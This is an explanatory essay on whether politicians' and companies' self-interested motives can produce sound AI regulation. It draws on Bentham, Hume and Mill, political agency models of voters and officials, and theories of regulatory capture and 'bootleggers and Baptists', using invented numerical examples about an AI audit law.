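# Can self-interested political motives produce good AI policy, and does the motive behind a rule matter to its effect?

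## The two questions and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy consists of the laws, executive orders and agency rules that govern how companies build, test, sell and use AI systems. Some of these rules are meant to prevent serious harms, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Supporters of the rules often stand to gain from them. A politician may expect votes, a company may expect an advantage over its rivals, a government may expect revenue or a military lead, and residents near a data centre may expect lower electricity bills.

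Critics of such rules tend to treat two questions as one. The first, about origin, is whether people who seek their own advantage can bring about a rule that makes AI safer. The second, about effect, is whether legislators' reasons for passing a rule matter once its text is settled. The answers are independent, because selfish backers might produce good rules fairly often, and those rules might still work less well than identical ones from makers with better motives. The questions also need different evidence. The history of a law that an industry wrote for itself bears on origin, but learning about effect requires comparing makers with different motives under the same text.

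### Motive, purpose, text and effect

Suppose a state senator is running for governor. Her polling shows that voters dislike AI companies, so she introduces a bill to regulate them. The bill requires any company that spends more than $100 million training a model to hire an outside auditor to test whether the model gives useful help with biological weapons, and to publish a summary before release. The aim stated in the preamble is to protect the public from catastrophe. The state's largest developer already pays for such audits, and it supports the bill because a smaller rival would have to start paying for them.

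The motive is the wish that leads a person to back the rule, such as a senator's wish for office or a developer's wish for market share. The stated purpose is the aim the rule's makers announce. The text is the wording that binds people, including whom it covers, what they must do and the penalty if they refuse. The effect is the difference the rule makes in the world.

Any of the four can change while the others stay the same. A senator who had no further ambitions and feared pandemics might have written an identical bill. An amendment might let each company choose its own test questions, in which case the preamble would still give protection as the bill's purpose, but the text would no longer provide much of it. The same text could also have opposite effects depending on which auditors are available. A competent auditor may find a fault that the developer then fixes. If good auditors are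 scarce, companies may hire a lenient one, get a clean report and release the model sooner than they otherwise would.

A motive counts as self-interested here if it is a wish for votes, money, power, revenue or local advantage that would lead someone to back a rule even if it made nobody else safer. This leaves room for mixed motives, since the senator can want office and fear pandemics as well. Perceived motive is the motive that the public or the regulated company believes a rule-maker had, whether or not the belief is right. The motives at issue in AI policy are these:

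- Votes: a politician backs a rule because she expects voters to reward her for it.
- Profit: a company backs a rule that burdens its rivals more than itself, or that heads off a stricter one.
- National power: a government restricts chip sales abroad to keep a military or economic lead.
- Revenue: a treasury takes a fee or a share of sales in return for permission.
- Political control: officials use rules on AI output to limit what people can read or say.
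- Local benefit: residents fight a data centre because of its noise, its water use or their own bills.
- Punishment of an opponent: an official turns a rule against a company or a state that has crossed him.

### What counts as a good rule

A good AI policy is a rule that lowers the chance or severity of serious harm from AI, at an acceptable cost, compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the chance of a serious accident over ten years is 5% today and falls to 3% after the audit bill becomes law. The bill's effect depends on what the risk would have been without it. If the risk would have stayed at 5%, the bill removed two percentage points. If developers were about to adopt the same audits voluntarily, the risk would have fallen to 3% anyway, and the bill added only its costs. If the bill displaced a stricter one that would have lowered the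 risk to 2%, it left the public less safe, even though the risk fell after it passed.

The same standard can favour flawed rules. A weak audit law passed by ambitious legislators may be better than the realistic alternative, if that alternative was no law at all. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, so researchers have to estimate it, for instance from similar places that never adopted one.

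A company that applauds a bill that would have passed anyway did not cause it to pass. So, to answer the question of origin by crediting self-interest with a good rule, one must also show that the rule would have failed, or passed later or in a weaker form, without the people who gained from it. That is hard when principled groups and groups that stand to profit back the same bill, a kind of coalition that the economist Bruce Yandle named "bootleggers and Baptists".

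### Bentham, Hume and Mill

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described a group of arguments that turn a debate away from a measure and towards the person proposing it in *The Book of Fallacies* (1824), which a friend edited from his unfinished papers. One of these arguments, the imputation of bad motive, holds that a measure must be bad because its proposer has bad motives. Bentham replied that motives are hidden, and that it would be absurd to give up a beneficial measure because of its author's motives. He also denied that any kind of motive is bad in itself. He argued that every motive is an expectation of some pleasure or of escape from some pain, and that harm lies in acts, though he allowed that hostile motives can make a harmful act worse.

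Bentham even thought that a measure that does no harm is better if its proposer profits from it, because public advantage consists of private advantages. This reasoning seems hasty when one person's profit is another's loss. In the audit example, the large developer may gain exactly the customers that its smaller rival loses, leaving the total advantage unchanged. Bentham avoided this objection by assuming that the measure does no harm, but people usually disagree about whether it does.

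His more practical argument is that people who reject whatever a bad man supports let him control their votes: "you miss the harbour, because he has steered into it". By this reasoning, if legislators treated industry support as proof of a bad bill, an AI company could kill an audit bill by praising it.

Bentham dealt separately with the suspicion that a harmless measure is a first step towards a harmful one. A person who raises it, he wrote, ought to prove that the proposer has the further plan, that the plan will succeed, that its result will be bad, and that it would not come about without the present measure. Otherwise legislators can vote the later measure down. That answer works well for a series of bills, but less well for a bill that creates an office with wide discretion (the decisions that a rule leaves to officials), because legislators may never vote on what the office does. Although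 Bentham set motives aside when judging a measure, in the same book he advised lawmakers designing an office to assume that anyone who holds a public trust will break it in every way that could profit him, and to put up every barrier that still lets him do the job.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had discussed that second idea in the previous century, in *Of the Independency of Parliament*. He reported that political writers held that anyone designing a government should suppose every man a knave who pursues only his private interest, and should arrange matters so that this interest makes him serve the public. Hume accepted the maxim but found it strange that it should be true in politics and "false in fact". He thought the reason was that people are more honest in private than in public life. Concern for honour restrains an individual, but a party member can count on his own side's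 approval for whatever helps it, and he soon learns to ignore the other side. Majority voting adds to the problem, because self-interest has to sway only a majority of a senate to decide what the whole senate does.

Hume therefore proposed examining the separate interest of each body that holds power and asking whether the division of power makes that interest coincide with the public's. His example was the House of Commons, which controlled the money and could have stripped the king of all his powers. It held back because doing so would have gone against the interest of most of its members, to whom the crown could offer paid posts. People called this influence corruption, but Hume thought some degree of it was necessary to the constitution. He also relied on the crown having help from "the honest and disinterested part of the house", so his example does not depend on self-interest alone.

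Hume's answer to the question of origin is therefore a conditional yes. The senator's ambition can produce a good audit law if voters can tell a working audit from a sham and will punish her for delivering a sham. If either condition fails, her ambition gives her no reason to prefer the working audit.

John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that the motive behind an act bears on the worth of the person but not on whether the act is right. A man who saves another from drowning does right whether he acts from duty or hopes to be paid. J. Llewellyn Davies, a clergyman, objected that a tyrant might save an enemy from drowning in order to torture him. Mill answered in a footnote that Davies had confused motive with intention. Intention is what a person wills to do, and motive is the feeling that makes him will it. The tyrant intends a rescue followed by torture, which is a different act from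 a rescue alone. Motive makes no moral difference to an act, Mill wrote, "when it makes no difference in the act".

The qualification matters for laws. If the senator intends only that auditors test models, her wish to be governor doesn't count against the bill. If she intends to use the audit reports to ruin a company that funded her opponent, she is doing something different, and passing the same text is the first step. Mill also granted that motives can indicate a habitual disposition that is likely to lead to useful or harmful actions. This is a large concession when the people who pass a rule go on making decisions under it.

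### The genetic fallacy and its limit

Philosophers call judging a belief by its historical or causal origin the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, suggested that the mistake is common in politics and gave the example of a politician who adopts a position on gun control only because a study shows that she cannot win otherwise. It would be fallacious to conclude from her motive that the position is wrong. If the position had instead lost her donations, we might admire her courage, but it would be just as fallacious to conclude from it that she is right.

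A belief's origin can still be good evidence of whether it is true. If a belief comes from a process that yields true beliefs much more often than false ones, such as looking at a cat from a few feet away in daylight, its origin supports it. Klement pointed out that using a belief's origin to show that it is false is harder, because the process has to be "anti-reliable", yielding false beliefs much more often than true ones. Wishful thinking is not anti-reliable, so a belief that comes from it lacks support but may still be true.

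Applied to policy, this means we can investigate how often a motive leads to bad rules instead of arguing about a politician's character. If seeking votes leads politicians to harmful rules no more often than other motives do, the senator's ambition is no reason to think worse of her bill. But if it regularly leads them to rules that look tough and achieve little, her ambition is a reason to doubt the bill even before anyone has studied it.

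In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the American Philosophical Association, 2021), the philosopher Maarten Boudry set a tighter limit, arguing that a claim's origin is irrelevant only to someone who has rock-solid independent evidence. His example is the public smoking ban, which by his account Nazi Germany was the first country to pass. Tobacco companies later used that history against bans elsewhere, but the argument failed because overwhelming evidence showed that smoking kills, regardless of who noticed it first. The evidence on what AI audits achieve is much weaker, so people rely on the word of those who propose them, which makes the proposers' motives relevant.

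Boudry and Klement differ more in emphasis than in substance. A profit motive weakens a backer's testimony. When the large developer says that audits will prevent disasters, a listener should discount the claim and rely on whatever else she knows about audits. She should not infer that audits fail unless the developer gains precisely when the rule is weak, for example because the rule lets it pick a lenient auditor.

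### Plotting intent against impact

*Why Imperfect Actors Still Move Technology Forward*, published in March 2026 by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, separates motive from effect in its policy advice. It sets out an "Intent-Impact Matrix" for judging what AI companies and governments do. One axis is intent, either strategic self-interest or a stated commitment to public welfare, and the other is impact, either a benefit or a harm to society. The think tank treats the axes as independent and gives advice for each of the four combinations.

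| Intent | Impact | Name | Example | Advice to governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Positive | Constructive pragmatism | AI companies accept outside safety tests to improve their image | Reward the result, for instance with contracts or tax breaks |
| Strategic | Negative | Strategic containment | Large firms propose rules that only large firms can meet | Keep the safety content and set lighter duties for small firms |
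| Public interest | Positive | Principled leadership | Companies fund independent safety research | Co-fund the work |
| Public interest | Negative | Misguided idealism | Developers release powerful open models without enough safeguards | Support safer open releases and require risk reports |

The Takshashila Institution's main case is the AI company Anthropic, which asked for rules on how the US Department of Defense would use its models. Critics responded by pointing to the company's past inconsistencies. The think tank classed the request as constructive pragmatism because it protected Anthropic's brand as a safety-focused developer and also made governments and other developers face a question about military AI. A companion "Principles Progression Ladder" has six rungs, from companies that invoke principles only when it suits them to companies that support shared governance of the industry.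 The think tank put Anthropic between the fourth and fifth rungs.

The matrix is a useful guard against Bentham's fallacy, but it has weaknesses. Its public-interest category rests on a stated commitment, which is a purpose in the terms used above and may hide any motive. More seriously, putting intent and impact on separate axes does not show that they are unrelated in practice. The matrix would look the same if nine in ten self-interested rules turned out to be harmful. It also sorts actions whose impact is already known, whereas a legislator has to vote before knowing it. In the Anthropic case, the benefit that the think tank credits is a change in the debate rather than a measured reduction in harm.

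### Who makes AI rules in the United States

Most of the AI cases come from the United States, so Hume's test has to start with the bodies that hold power there. Congress can pass laws for the entire country and can displace state laws on the same matter, which is called preemption. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reported that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2026. The states have legislated instead, introducing 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacting 131, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

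The president and federal agencies control AI chip exports and have also tried to limit state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists a December 2025 executive order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, a White House plan for legislation, and a proposed statement by the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection agency. None of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that the executive has no power to preempt state law by itself.

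The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting duties on developers of the largest models. In November 2026 one of its two sponsors proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Under the standard for good policy given above, that choice could decide whether the bill makes anyone safer, because a modest federal law that overrides stricter state laws can be worse than none. Democrats won both chambers that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), while Republicans keep the White House. The law firm Crowell & Moring therefore considers the scope and timing of any federal law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

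## When politicians want votes: models of good and bad results

Hume's conditional yes left open how much voters must see before a politician's ambition benefits them. Economists and political scientists formalised that question in the twentieth century. In many of their models, they assume an official cares only about her own gain and examine when wanting to stay in office leads her to serve voters anyway.

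### Policy as a by-product

In *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), the economist Joseph Schumpeter compared a political issue to a hill that two armies fight over. A general wants the hill because it helps him beat the enemy, and a party takes up an issue because winning on it helps the party gain or keep power. Parliaments still produce laws, much as firms that care only about profit still produce food and clothing. Schumpeter concluded that understanding legislation should start from the struggle for office.

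*An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (Downs, 1957) treats policy as a by-product of private motives. Parties in the theory want only the income, prestige and power of office, and they choose whatever policies will win votes. Downs compares them to a coal miner, whose work is useful to other people but who does it for the income.

Competition for votes can produce bad policy, and Downs warned against assuming that it produces the best policy for society. His main concern was information. One vote almost never decides an election, so a citizen who spends a weekend studying AI audits gains practically nothing by voting more wisely. It is rational for her to know only what she picks up from the news and conversation. People who can pay to persuade others then have more influence than their own votes give them. Parties also need money for persuasion and can sell policy favours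 to get it. A large AI developer has both the money and a strong interest in the outcome.

Downs took voters' tastes as fixed, whereas Schumpeter thought that politicians largely shape what voters want. Schumpeter also noticed that parties don't compete over some issues. Party leaders may not see the value of an issue that nobody has campaigned on, or the government and the opposition may tacitly avoid it because it is technically difficult. An outsider may take up such an issue. Occasionally someone enters politics just to settle one question, as Schumpeter thought the British free-trade campaigner Richard Cobden perhaps did. AI safety is technical enough to be neglected in this way, and as long as parties see no votes in it, electoral competition gives them no reason to make policy on it.

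### The political agency model

In a political agency model, voters are employers and the official is their agent, whose interests differ from theirs. In *The Control of Politicians*, Barro (1973) imagined an officeholder who lets the government overpay its suppliers and takes part of the excess for himself, for instance as campaign contributions or business for his law firm. He therefore spends more than the public wants. Voters can threaten to vote him out if he spends too much, but Barro found that the threat is only partly effective. Its effect depends on how much he can gain by misbehaving, his salary and how often elections are held.

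The economist Timothy Besley, in *Paying Politicians*, added differences in character among politicians. Some want what voters want, while others gain privately from doing something else. Each can serve up to two terms. In her first term, a selfish politician compares her private gain from a bad choice, r, with the value to her of a second term, β(μ + E). Here E is the value of holding office, μ is the average private gain she can expect in that term, and β is a discount for the wait. If voters will re-elect her for a good choice, she makes one when r is no larger than β(μ + E).

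Besley's voters always see how well they fared before they vote. Voters judging AI policy often won't, so a version for AI needs one more quantity. Let W be the value of re-election, and let q be the chance that voters discover a bad choice before the election. The official then reasons as follows:

1. If she chooses well, voters re-elect her and she gets W.
2. If she chooses badly, she gets r now and keeps her office with probability 1 − q, for a total of r + (1 − q)W.
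3. She chooses well if W is at least r + (1 − q)W, which simplifies to qW ≥ r.

Suppose the ambitious senator from the audit example is now governor, and her officials must make AI developers repair dangerous faults. Enforcement costs money and annoys donors, so neglecting it is worth r = 4 to her, while re-election is worth W = 10. With these invented numbers, q must reach 0.4 before she enforces the law.

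| How voters would learn of neglect | q | Expected loss from neglect (qW) | Gain from neglect (r) | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only through a disaster, which happens in 5% of terms | 0.05 | 0.5 | 4 | Neglect |
| Through a compulsory audit, published before the election | 0.5 | 5 | 4 | Enforcement |

Without the audit, re-election would have to be worth 80 to make her enforce the law. With the audit, she enforces it even though her motives are the same. A governor who cared only about safety would enforce it in both cases. So a selfish governor acts like a public-spirited one only if voters are likely enough to see what she does.

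The calculation also assumes that exposure ends her career. In a real election, AI enforcement is one issue among dozens. If exposure halved her chance of re-election instead, q would have to reach 0.8.

Voters must also want roughly the same thing. In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, Ferejohn (1986) showed what can happen when each voter judges an official only by his own share of the benefits. The official needs only a bare majority, so she satisfies the voters who demand least. Those left out lower their demands to join the majority, and this continues until she can win without giving anyone anything. She loses this advantage if voters judge her by the total benefit instead. Preventing an AI disaster protects nearly everyone, so voters may agree on it more easily than on a subsidy they have to divide.

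In Ferejohn's model, voters see results, which depend on luck as well as effort. They set a minimum standard for re-election, and the official learns how lucky she is before deciding how hard to work. She coasts if the standard is too low and gives up if it is too high. In his simplest case, where all levels of luck from none to the maximum are equally likely, the best standard leads her to try exactly half the time. The other half of the time, conditions are so bad that meeting the standard would take more effort than keeping the office is worth to her. Ferejohn thought voters should hold this standard constant, but Gieczewski and Li (2023), in *Incumbent performance and electoral control: a comment*, found an error in his solution. Voters do better by starting strict and growing more lenient, because the official then works harder early on.

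Ferejohn also draws conclusions relevant to the United States. He concludes that officials gain more from office when they have a greater information advantage over voters. He also concludes that a two-party system weakens voters' control, because a party that loses office can expect to return when its only rival performs badly.

### Choosing officials as well as disciplining them

An official who cannot run again has nothing to fear from voters, so Besley's selfish officials always do as they please in their second term. Ferejohn pointed out that if voters know every official will misbehave in her last term, they have no reason to reelect her for that term. She would foresee this and misbehave in the term before, and so on back to her first term. Ferejohn avoided this problem by treating the competitors as parties, which last indefinitely and can discipline their members.

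The collapse does not happen in Besley's model because some politicians in it are public-spirited. Voters re-elect a governor who behaved well, since she may be public-spirited. A selfish governor behaves well to pass as public-spirited, so her good conduct depends on there being politicians with better motives than hers.

Suppose half of all candidates are public-spirited, and selfish ones behave well in 20% of their first terms. Voters then see good conduct in 60% of first terms, and 83% of the officials they re-elect are public-spirited. If a higher salary makes office more attractive, that 20% might rise to 40%. Good conduct in first terms rises to 70%, but a good record is now weaker evidence of public spirit. Only 71% of re-elected officials are public-spirited, so conduct in second terms gets worse. In Besley's model voters are still better off, because the early improvement outweighs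 the later loss.

### Pandering

In the models so far, voters know which choice serves them. When they are mistaken and the official knows it, her wish for votes can lead her to make the choice they favor anyway. Political scientists call this pandering.

*Leadership and Pandering* (2001), by Brandice Canes-Wrone, Michael Herron and Kenneth Shotts, models how an incumbent seeking re-election chooses between popular and unpopular policies. An article by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) explained the result by an "asymmetric burden of proof". An incumbent who chooses the popular policy is safe unless voters learn that it was wrong, while one who chooses the unpopular policy needs them to learn that it was right. If voters probably won't find out before the election, the popular choice is better for her career even when it is unlikely to be correct.

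Suppose voters want a warning label on every AI product, but the governor has good evidence that inspecting a few large developers would prevent more harm. Voters have a 5% chance of learning which policy was right before they vote. In a simplified model, she keeps her office with probability 95% if she chooses labels and 5% if she chooses inspections. If she values re-election at 10, choosing inspections reduces its expected value by 9, so she will choose labels even if she cares about safety and values the extra protection at 6. If voters' chance of learning the truth rises to 30%, inspections reduce that expected value by only 4, and she chooses them. An official with a good motive may therefore still pander if she also values her office, perhaps because of the good she hopes to do in it.

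The full model's results are less bleak because they also depend on how competent the incumbent is and how good her challenger is. Under some conditions, she improves her chances of reelection by choosing an unpopular policy that serves the public, but under others the election gives her a reason to choose one that is both unpopular and harmful.

Perceived motive can also cause pandering, in a variant that Besley described. If voters know that selfish politicians lean towards one choice, and the results appear only after the election, an honest politician may make the opposite choice to prove her honesty, even when she knows that choice is wrong. For example, a governor whose voters suspect that developers have bought their politicians might reject a sound AI rule because developers support it. Raising the value of office makes this pandering worse, whereas it improves conduct in the basic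 model.

One remedy is to give some decisions to officials who never face voters. Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* compares three arrangements, in which the public, elected "politicians" or unelected "judges" make the decisions. Elections let the public screen and discipline officials, but may also make them pander and give too little weight to the welfare of minorities. An independent AI regulator, like the judges, would have less reason to pander, but voters could not remove a lazy or corrupt one. The case for independence is stronger where results come slowly, because elections then do little to discipline officials.

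Openness about results is another remedy. In another model, about public deficits, Maskin and Tirole have officials spend money on groups of voters to show that they share those voters' concerns. If voters don't know how inclined an official is to spend and can't see how her spending affects the deficit, she panders and runs a larger deficit than an unelected official would. If they can see the deficit, their uncertainty about her inclination to spend may make her more careful with money.

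### The weak reward for prevention

A governor who prevents a disaster gets little credit, because voters see only an ordinary term in office. Suppose a serious AI accident happens in 5% of terms under a careless governor and 1% under a careful one, and voters initially think the governor is equally likely to be either. Their estimate that the governor is careful should then move from 50% to only about 51% after a term with no accident, but to about 17% after a term with one.

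Removal from office is a severe penalty, but voters rarely impose it and sometimes impose it on the wrong person. If they remove any governor who presides over an accident, taking care reduces her chance of removal by only four percentage points. With re-election worth 10 to her, that reduction is worth 0.4, a tenth of what she gains by neglecting the problem. Voters can see relief after a disaster more easily than prevention beforehand, so the theory predicts that they will reward relief more. Researchers can check this prediction against disaster spending and election results.

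### Wittman against Caplan

In *The Myth of Democratic Failure* (1995), the economist Donald Wittman argued that democratic politics is highly competitive and tends towards efficient results. He thought claims of democratic failure usually rest on implausible assumptions about voters or political competition. Voters don't need to study policy themselves, because they can rely on a party's reputation or a trusted group's endorsement, and they can discount claims from people with an obvious interest. A challenger gains by exposing the incumbent's mistakes. Voters' errors also tend to cancel out if about as many people err in one direction as in the other. For the neglectful governor, this means q is higher than it looks, because her opponents are searching for the neglect.

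Bryan Caplan, another economist, replied that voters tend to err in the same direction. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) he argued that people hold false beliefs about economics that they find comforting, because a mistaken vote does almost no harm to the person who casts it. His standard example is foreign trade. If most voters wrongly believe that tariffs make the country richer, their errors don't cancel out, and elections push politicians to impose tariffs even when the politicians know the belief is false. Better monitoring of politicians won't help, because it only makes them follow the voters' mistaken belief more closely.

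Caplan also used this argument against agency theory. In *Principled Agents?*, Besley (2007) looked for a middle way between trust in government and suspicion of it, asking which institutions and incentives make government work and how societies select their politicians. In his review of the book, which he excerpted on Econlib (2008), Caplan blamed voters for many of the failures attributed to politicians in such models. He wrote that voters give politicians terrible incentives, such as the same pay however well or badly they govern, and then complain about the results.

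Besley defended flat pay for politicians in *Paying Politicians*. Officials have many tasks, the easiest to measure aren't always the most important, and a bonus for measurable results would draw attention away from the rest. The argument applies well to AI safety, where a regulator could count completed inspections much more easily than accidents avoided. But it also raises a problem for elections, since voters who reward measurable results create the same distortion.

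Wittman's argument is strongest where someone profits from correcting voters and can show them convincing evidence, and Caplan's is strongest where voters share a false belief that persists despite good evidence against it. It is hard to tell which describes AI risk. Caplan identified voters' errors partly by comparing their beliefs with those of economists, but AI researchers disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is. Elections would produce too little protection if voters are too calm, and might produce rules that do more harm than good if voters are too frightened.

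### How AI risk changes what voters see

Three features of severe AI risk lower q. Severe accidents are rare, so a governor can neglect them for years without visible consequences. The technology is also opaque, so investigators may be unable to tell whether an accident came from weak enforcement, a developer's mistake or bad luck. Finally, the harm can be delayed. A member of the US House elected in November 2026 faces voters again two years later, so a harm that takes three years to appear comes too late to affect that vote.

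The effects of these features multiply. If neglect leads to an accident in one term out of ten, investigators trace half of those accidents to the neglect, and half of those findings come out before the election, then voters have a 2.5% chance (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5) of discovering the neglect before they vote.

Ferejohn's model also assumes the official knows more than the voters, but with AI the developer may know more than either. A governor who doesn't understand an AI system's faults may neglect them without choosing to, and no electoral threat can make her act on information she lacks. An audit whose results go to both her and the public deals with her lack of information as well as the voters'.

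An accident with a clear cause, a leak from inside a company, or a challenger who makes neglect a campaign issue can each raise q. Compulsory reporting of near misses could raise it even without a disaster, because near misses are more common. If neglect produced a near miss in 80% of terms, and investigators explained three-quarters of these and published three-quarters of those findings in time, q would be 0.45, just enough to make the governor enforce the law.

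A selfish governor would not volunteer for such audits. Legislators might impose them on her, since the reports would threaten her career more than theirs, and members of the opposing party could benefit from the findings. Hume hoped that dividing power would set one body's interest against another's in this way.

Public alarm after an accident can also lead to ineffective laws. Voters can easily see whether their legislators passed a law. If they still can't tell a working audit from a sham, their alarm gives legislators a strong reason to pass something but hardly any reason to make it effective, especially if a working audit would drive away donors.

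## When companies want favourable rules: models of good and bad results

In the election models, donors' only role was to give a governor a reason to neglect an audit law. Companies also ask for laws themselves, and economists have a separate group of theories about which laws they want, when they get them and who pays.

### Stigler and the demand for regulation

The Chicago economist George Stigler started this line of work in 1971 with *The theory of economic regulation*, in which he argued that industries usually acquire their regulation and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. He treated burdensome rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, as exceptions. Readers now associate the article with regulatory capture, in which a rule or regulator serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. Carrigan and Coglianese pointed out in *George J.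 Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase.

A government can lawfully compel people, which no company can do. Stigler thought an industry might want to use that power to get cash, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its products (or promote goods used with them), and enforce prices. Cash has the drawback of attracting new firms, which take a share of it. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which raised consumers' costs by about $5 billion a year. He reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry, but the existing refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

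Stigler thought consumers, who far outnumber refiners, would reject the quotas in a direct and informed vote. But consumers elect representatives who decide hundreds of questions at once, and like Downs's voters they had little reason to study oil policy, since the quotas cost each American only about $25 a year. The refiners gained enough to pay for lobbyists and campaigns. A legislator who refuses favours to ten industries gives all ten a reason to fund her opponent, while the people she protected hardly notice. ProMarket (2021) traced this part of the theory to the economist Mancur Olson, who had explained why small groups organise more easily than large ones, where each member is tempted to free ride by leaving the work to others.

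Stigler's evidence was weaker than his conclusion. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, which were taking business from the railways. Comparing the 48 states, he found higher limits for four-wheel trucks where farms had more trucks, where railway hauls were longer (so that trucks competed with them less), and where more of the roads had a good surface. These three factors together accounted for about half of the variation between states. The first two reflected private interests, but he had included road surface because the public would worry about heavy trucks damaging poor roads. His results therefore left some room for the public interest, although he noted that states might have built good roads because trucks were useful there. He also studied when states began to license eleven occupations, and admitted that those results were "not robust". A later retrospective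 in ProMarket listed overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

### Peltzman's amendment

In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman qualified the theory. According to Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Peltzman argued that no interest group gets everything it wants, because regulators have to balance the political demands on them and so serve at least part of the public interest.

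An invented example shows why a politician stops short of the price that maximises a company's profit. Suppose a licence gives one company a monopoly on an AI service. Twenty million people would buy the service at cost, and each dollar added to the price drives away a million of them. The company's profit is highest when the price is $10 above cost. A politician controls the price, and she gains four times as much support from a dollar of company profit as she loses from a dollar of customers' losses.

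| Price increase | Company gains | Customers lose | Customers' loss as she weighs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dollar | $19 million | $19.5 million | $4.9 million |
| Ninth dollar | $3 million | $11.5 million | $2.9 million |
| Tenth dollar | $1 million | $10.5 million | $2.6 million |

She allows the first nine dollars but not the tenth, because near the company's preferred price a further increase adds little to its profit while still hurting customers. If customers organised and got her to give their losses twice as much weight, she would stop at $7. The company still gets some favourable treatment in both cases, so it is more useful to ask how much an industry's opponents made it give up than whether the industry influenced the rule.

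### Becker and the cost of waste

In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence*, Becker (1983) shifted attention from politicians to the groups that pressure them. One group wants a subsidy that another would pay for. The result depends on each group's size, how efficiently it produces pressure, how much influence further pressure adds, and the deadweight cost, which is the part of the payers' loss that nobody receives.

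Suppose a legislature could give AI developers $100 million in either of two ways. A tax credit would cost everyone else $120 million, while a ban on foreign models would cost them $300 million. Those paying would lose two and a half times as much from the ban, so they have more reason to fight it. If both groups are organised, the credit is more likely to pass. In Becker's theory, waste also discourages the subsidised group from lobbying, since the group receives less of each dollar taken from others.

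Competition among selfish groups can therefore produce good rules. Suppose audits would cost developers $100 million and prevent $400 million in expected damage each year. The people spared the damage would have four times as much at stake as the developers and could outspend them. Becker argued that this reconciles the view that government corrects market failures with the view that it favours the powerful, because the same competition produces both results.

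The good result requires that the people who lose from a rule can organise against it. Stigler had found some support for this in the licensing of veterinarians, the only occupation in his sample with a well-defined set of customers. States with many livestock relative to their rural population, where farmers had more reason to resist, introduced licensing later.

Future victims of an AI accident are much less able to lobby than livestock farmers. Suppose the $400 million in expected damage comes from a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that costs Americans $400 billion. That is about $1.20 a year for each of 330 million people, while five developers sharing the audit bill would pay $20 million each. The developers will hire lobbyists, but hardly anyone will do so to save $1.20. The victims also don't know who they are. Some may be children, and others may live abroad and have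 no vote. Survivors would have a strong reason to organise after the accident, but that would be too late to prevent it. So Becker's mechanism may fail for AI safety even when a rule's benefits greatly exceed its costs, unless somebody else lobbies for the victims.

Becker's claim that less wasteful methods win is open to dispute. Stigler's refiners got quotas that cost consumers about twice what the industry would have accepted in cash. *Inefficient Redistribution*, an article in the American Political Science Review, offers another reason for such choices. Farmers' political power depends on their numbers. A price subsidy keeps people in farming and attracts new farmers, so it may suit the group better than a less wasteful payment that lets them leave. By the same reasoning, an AI rule that creates thousands of compliance jobs could survive because of those jobs, whether or not it prevents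 accidents.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle's theory came from his work at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, which he joined in 1976 and where he reviewed proposed federal regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many already knew it, he recalled in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). He was more surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared he would succeed in removing them.

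Yandle concluded that regulators preferred simple rules that treat everyone alike because these were easier to enforce and left fewer decisions to get wrong, even when a flexible rule would achieve the same result more cheaply. Companies and workers wanted protection from competition, new technology and losses. His example was the law that closes bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support it because they object to drinking, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support it because it shuts their legal competitors for a day.

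In the 1999 essay, Yandle described what each side contributes. The Baptists give the rule a public moral case, so politicians can defend it and voters can feel good about supporting it. They also watch whether officials enforce it, so the bootleggers don't have to. The bootleggers spend some of their expected profits on politics. Yandle wrote that neither moral appeals nor campaign money is enough alone.

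Suppose a legislator who backs an AI audit bill would lose 10 points of support among its opponents. Safety groups can bring her 6 points in votes and goodwill, and a large developer can bring 6 in campaign money. Neither offer alone makes up for her loss, but together they do. The developer's money might be worth less than 6 without the safety groups, because voters would see the bill as a favour to a donor. In this example self-interest meets the strict test for credit, because the bill would have failed without the company that profits from it.

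Econlib's *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* objected that the 1983 article leaves out voters. If voters are angry enough about AI, a legislator may not need the developer's money, and the bill could pass in a form the developer dislikes.

The theory is most useful for predicting the form of a rule. Yandle noted that bootleggers would support a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays but not a ban on drinking it, because they want less competition rather than less drinking. Companies tend to prefer a rule that prescribes a technology they already use over one that sets a result and lets each firm find the cheapest way to reach it. He listed other signs that a rule favours existing producers, including stricter limits for new plants than for old ones and clauses that exempt those producers. In AI policy, the signs might include a required testing method that the largest developer already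 uses, or an exemption for models already on sale.

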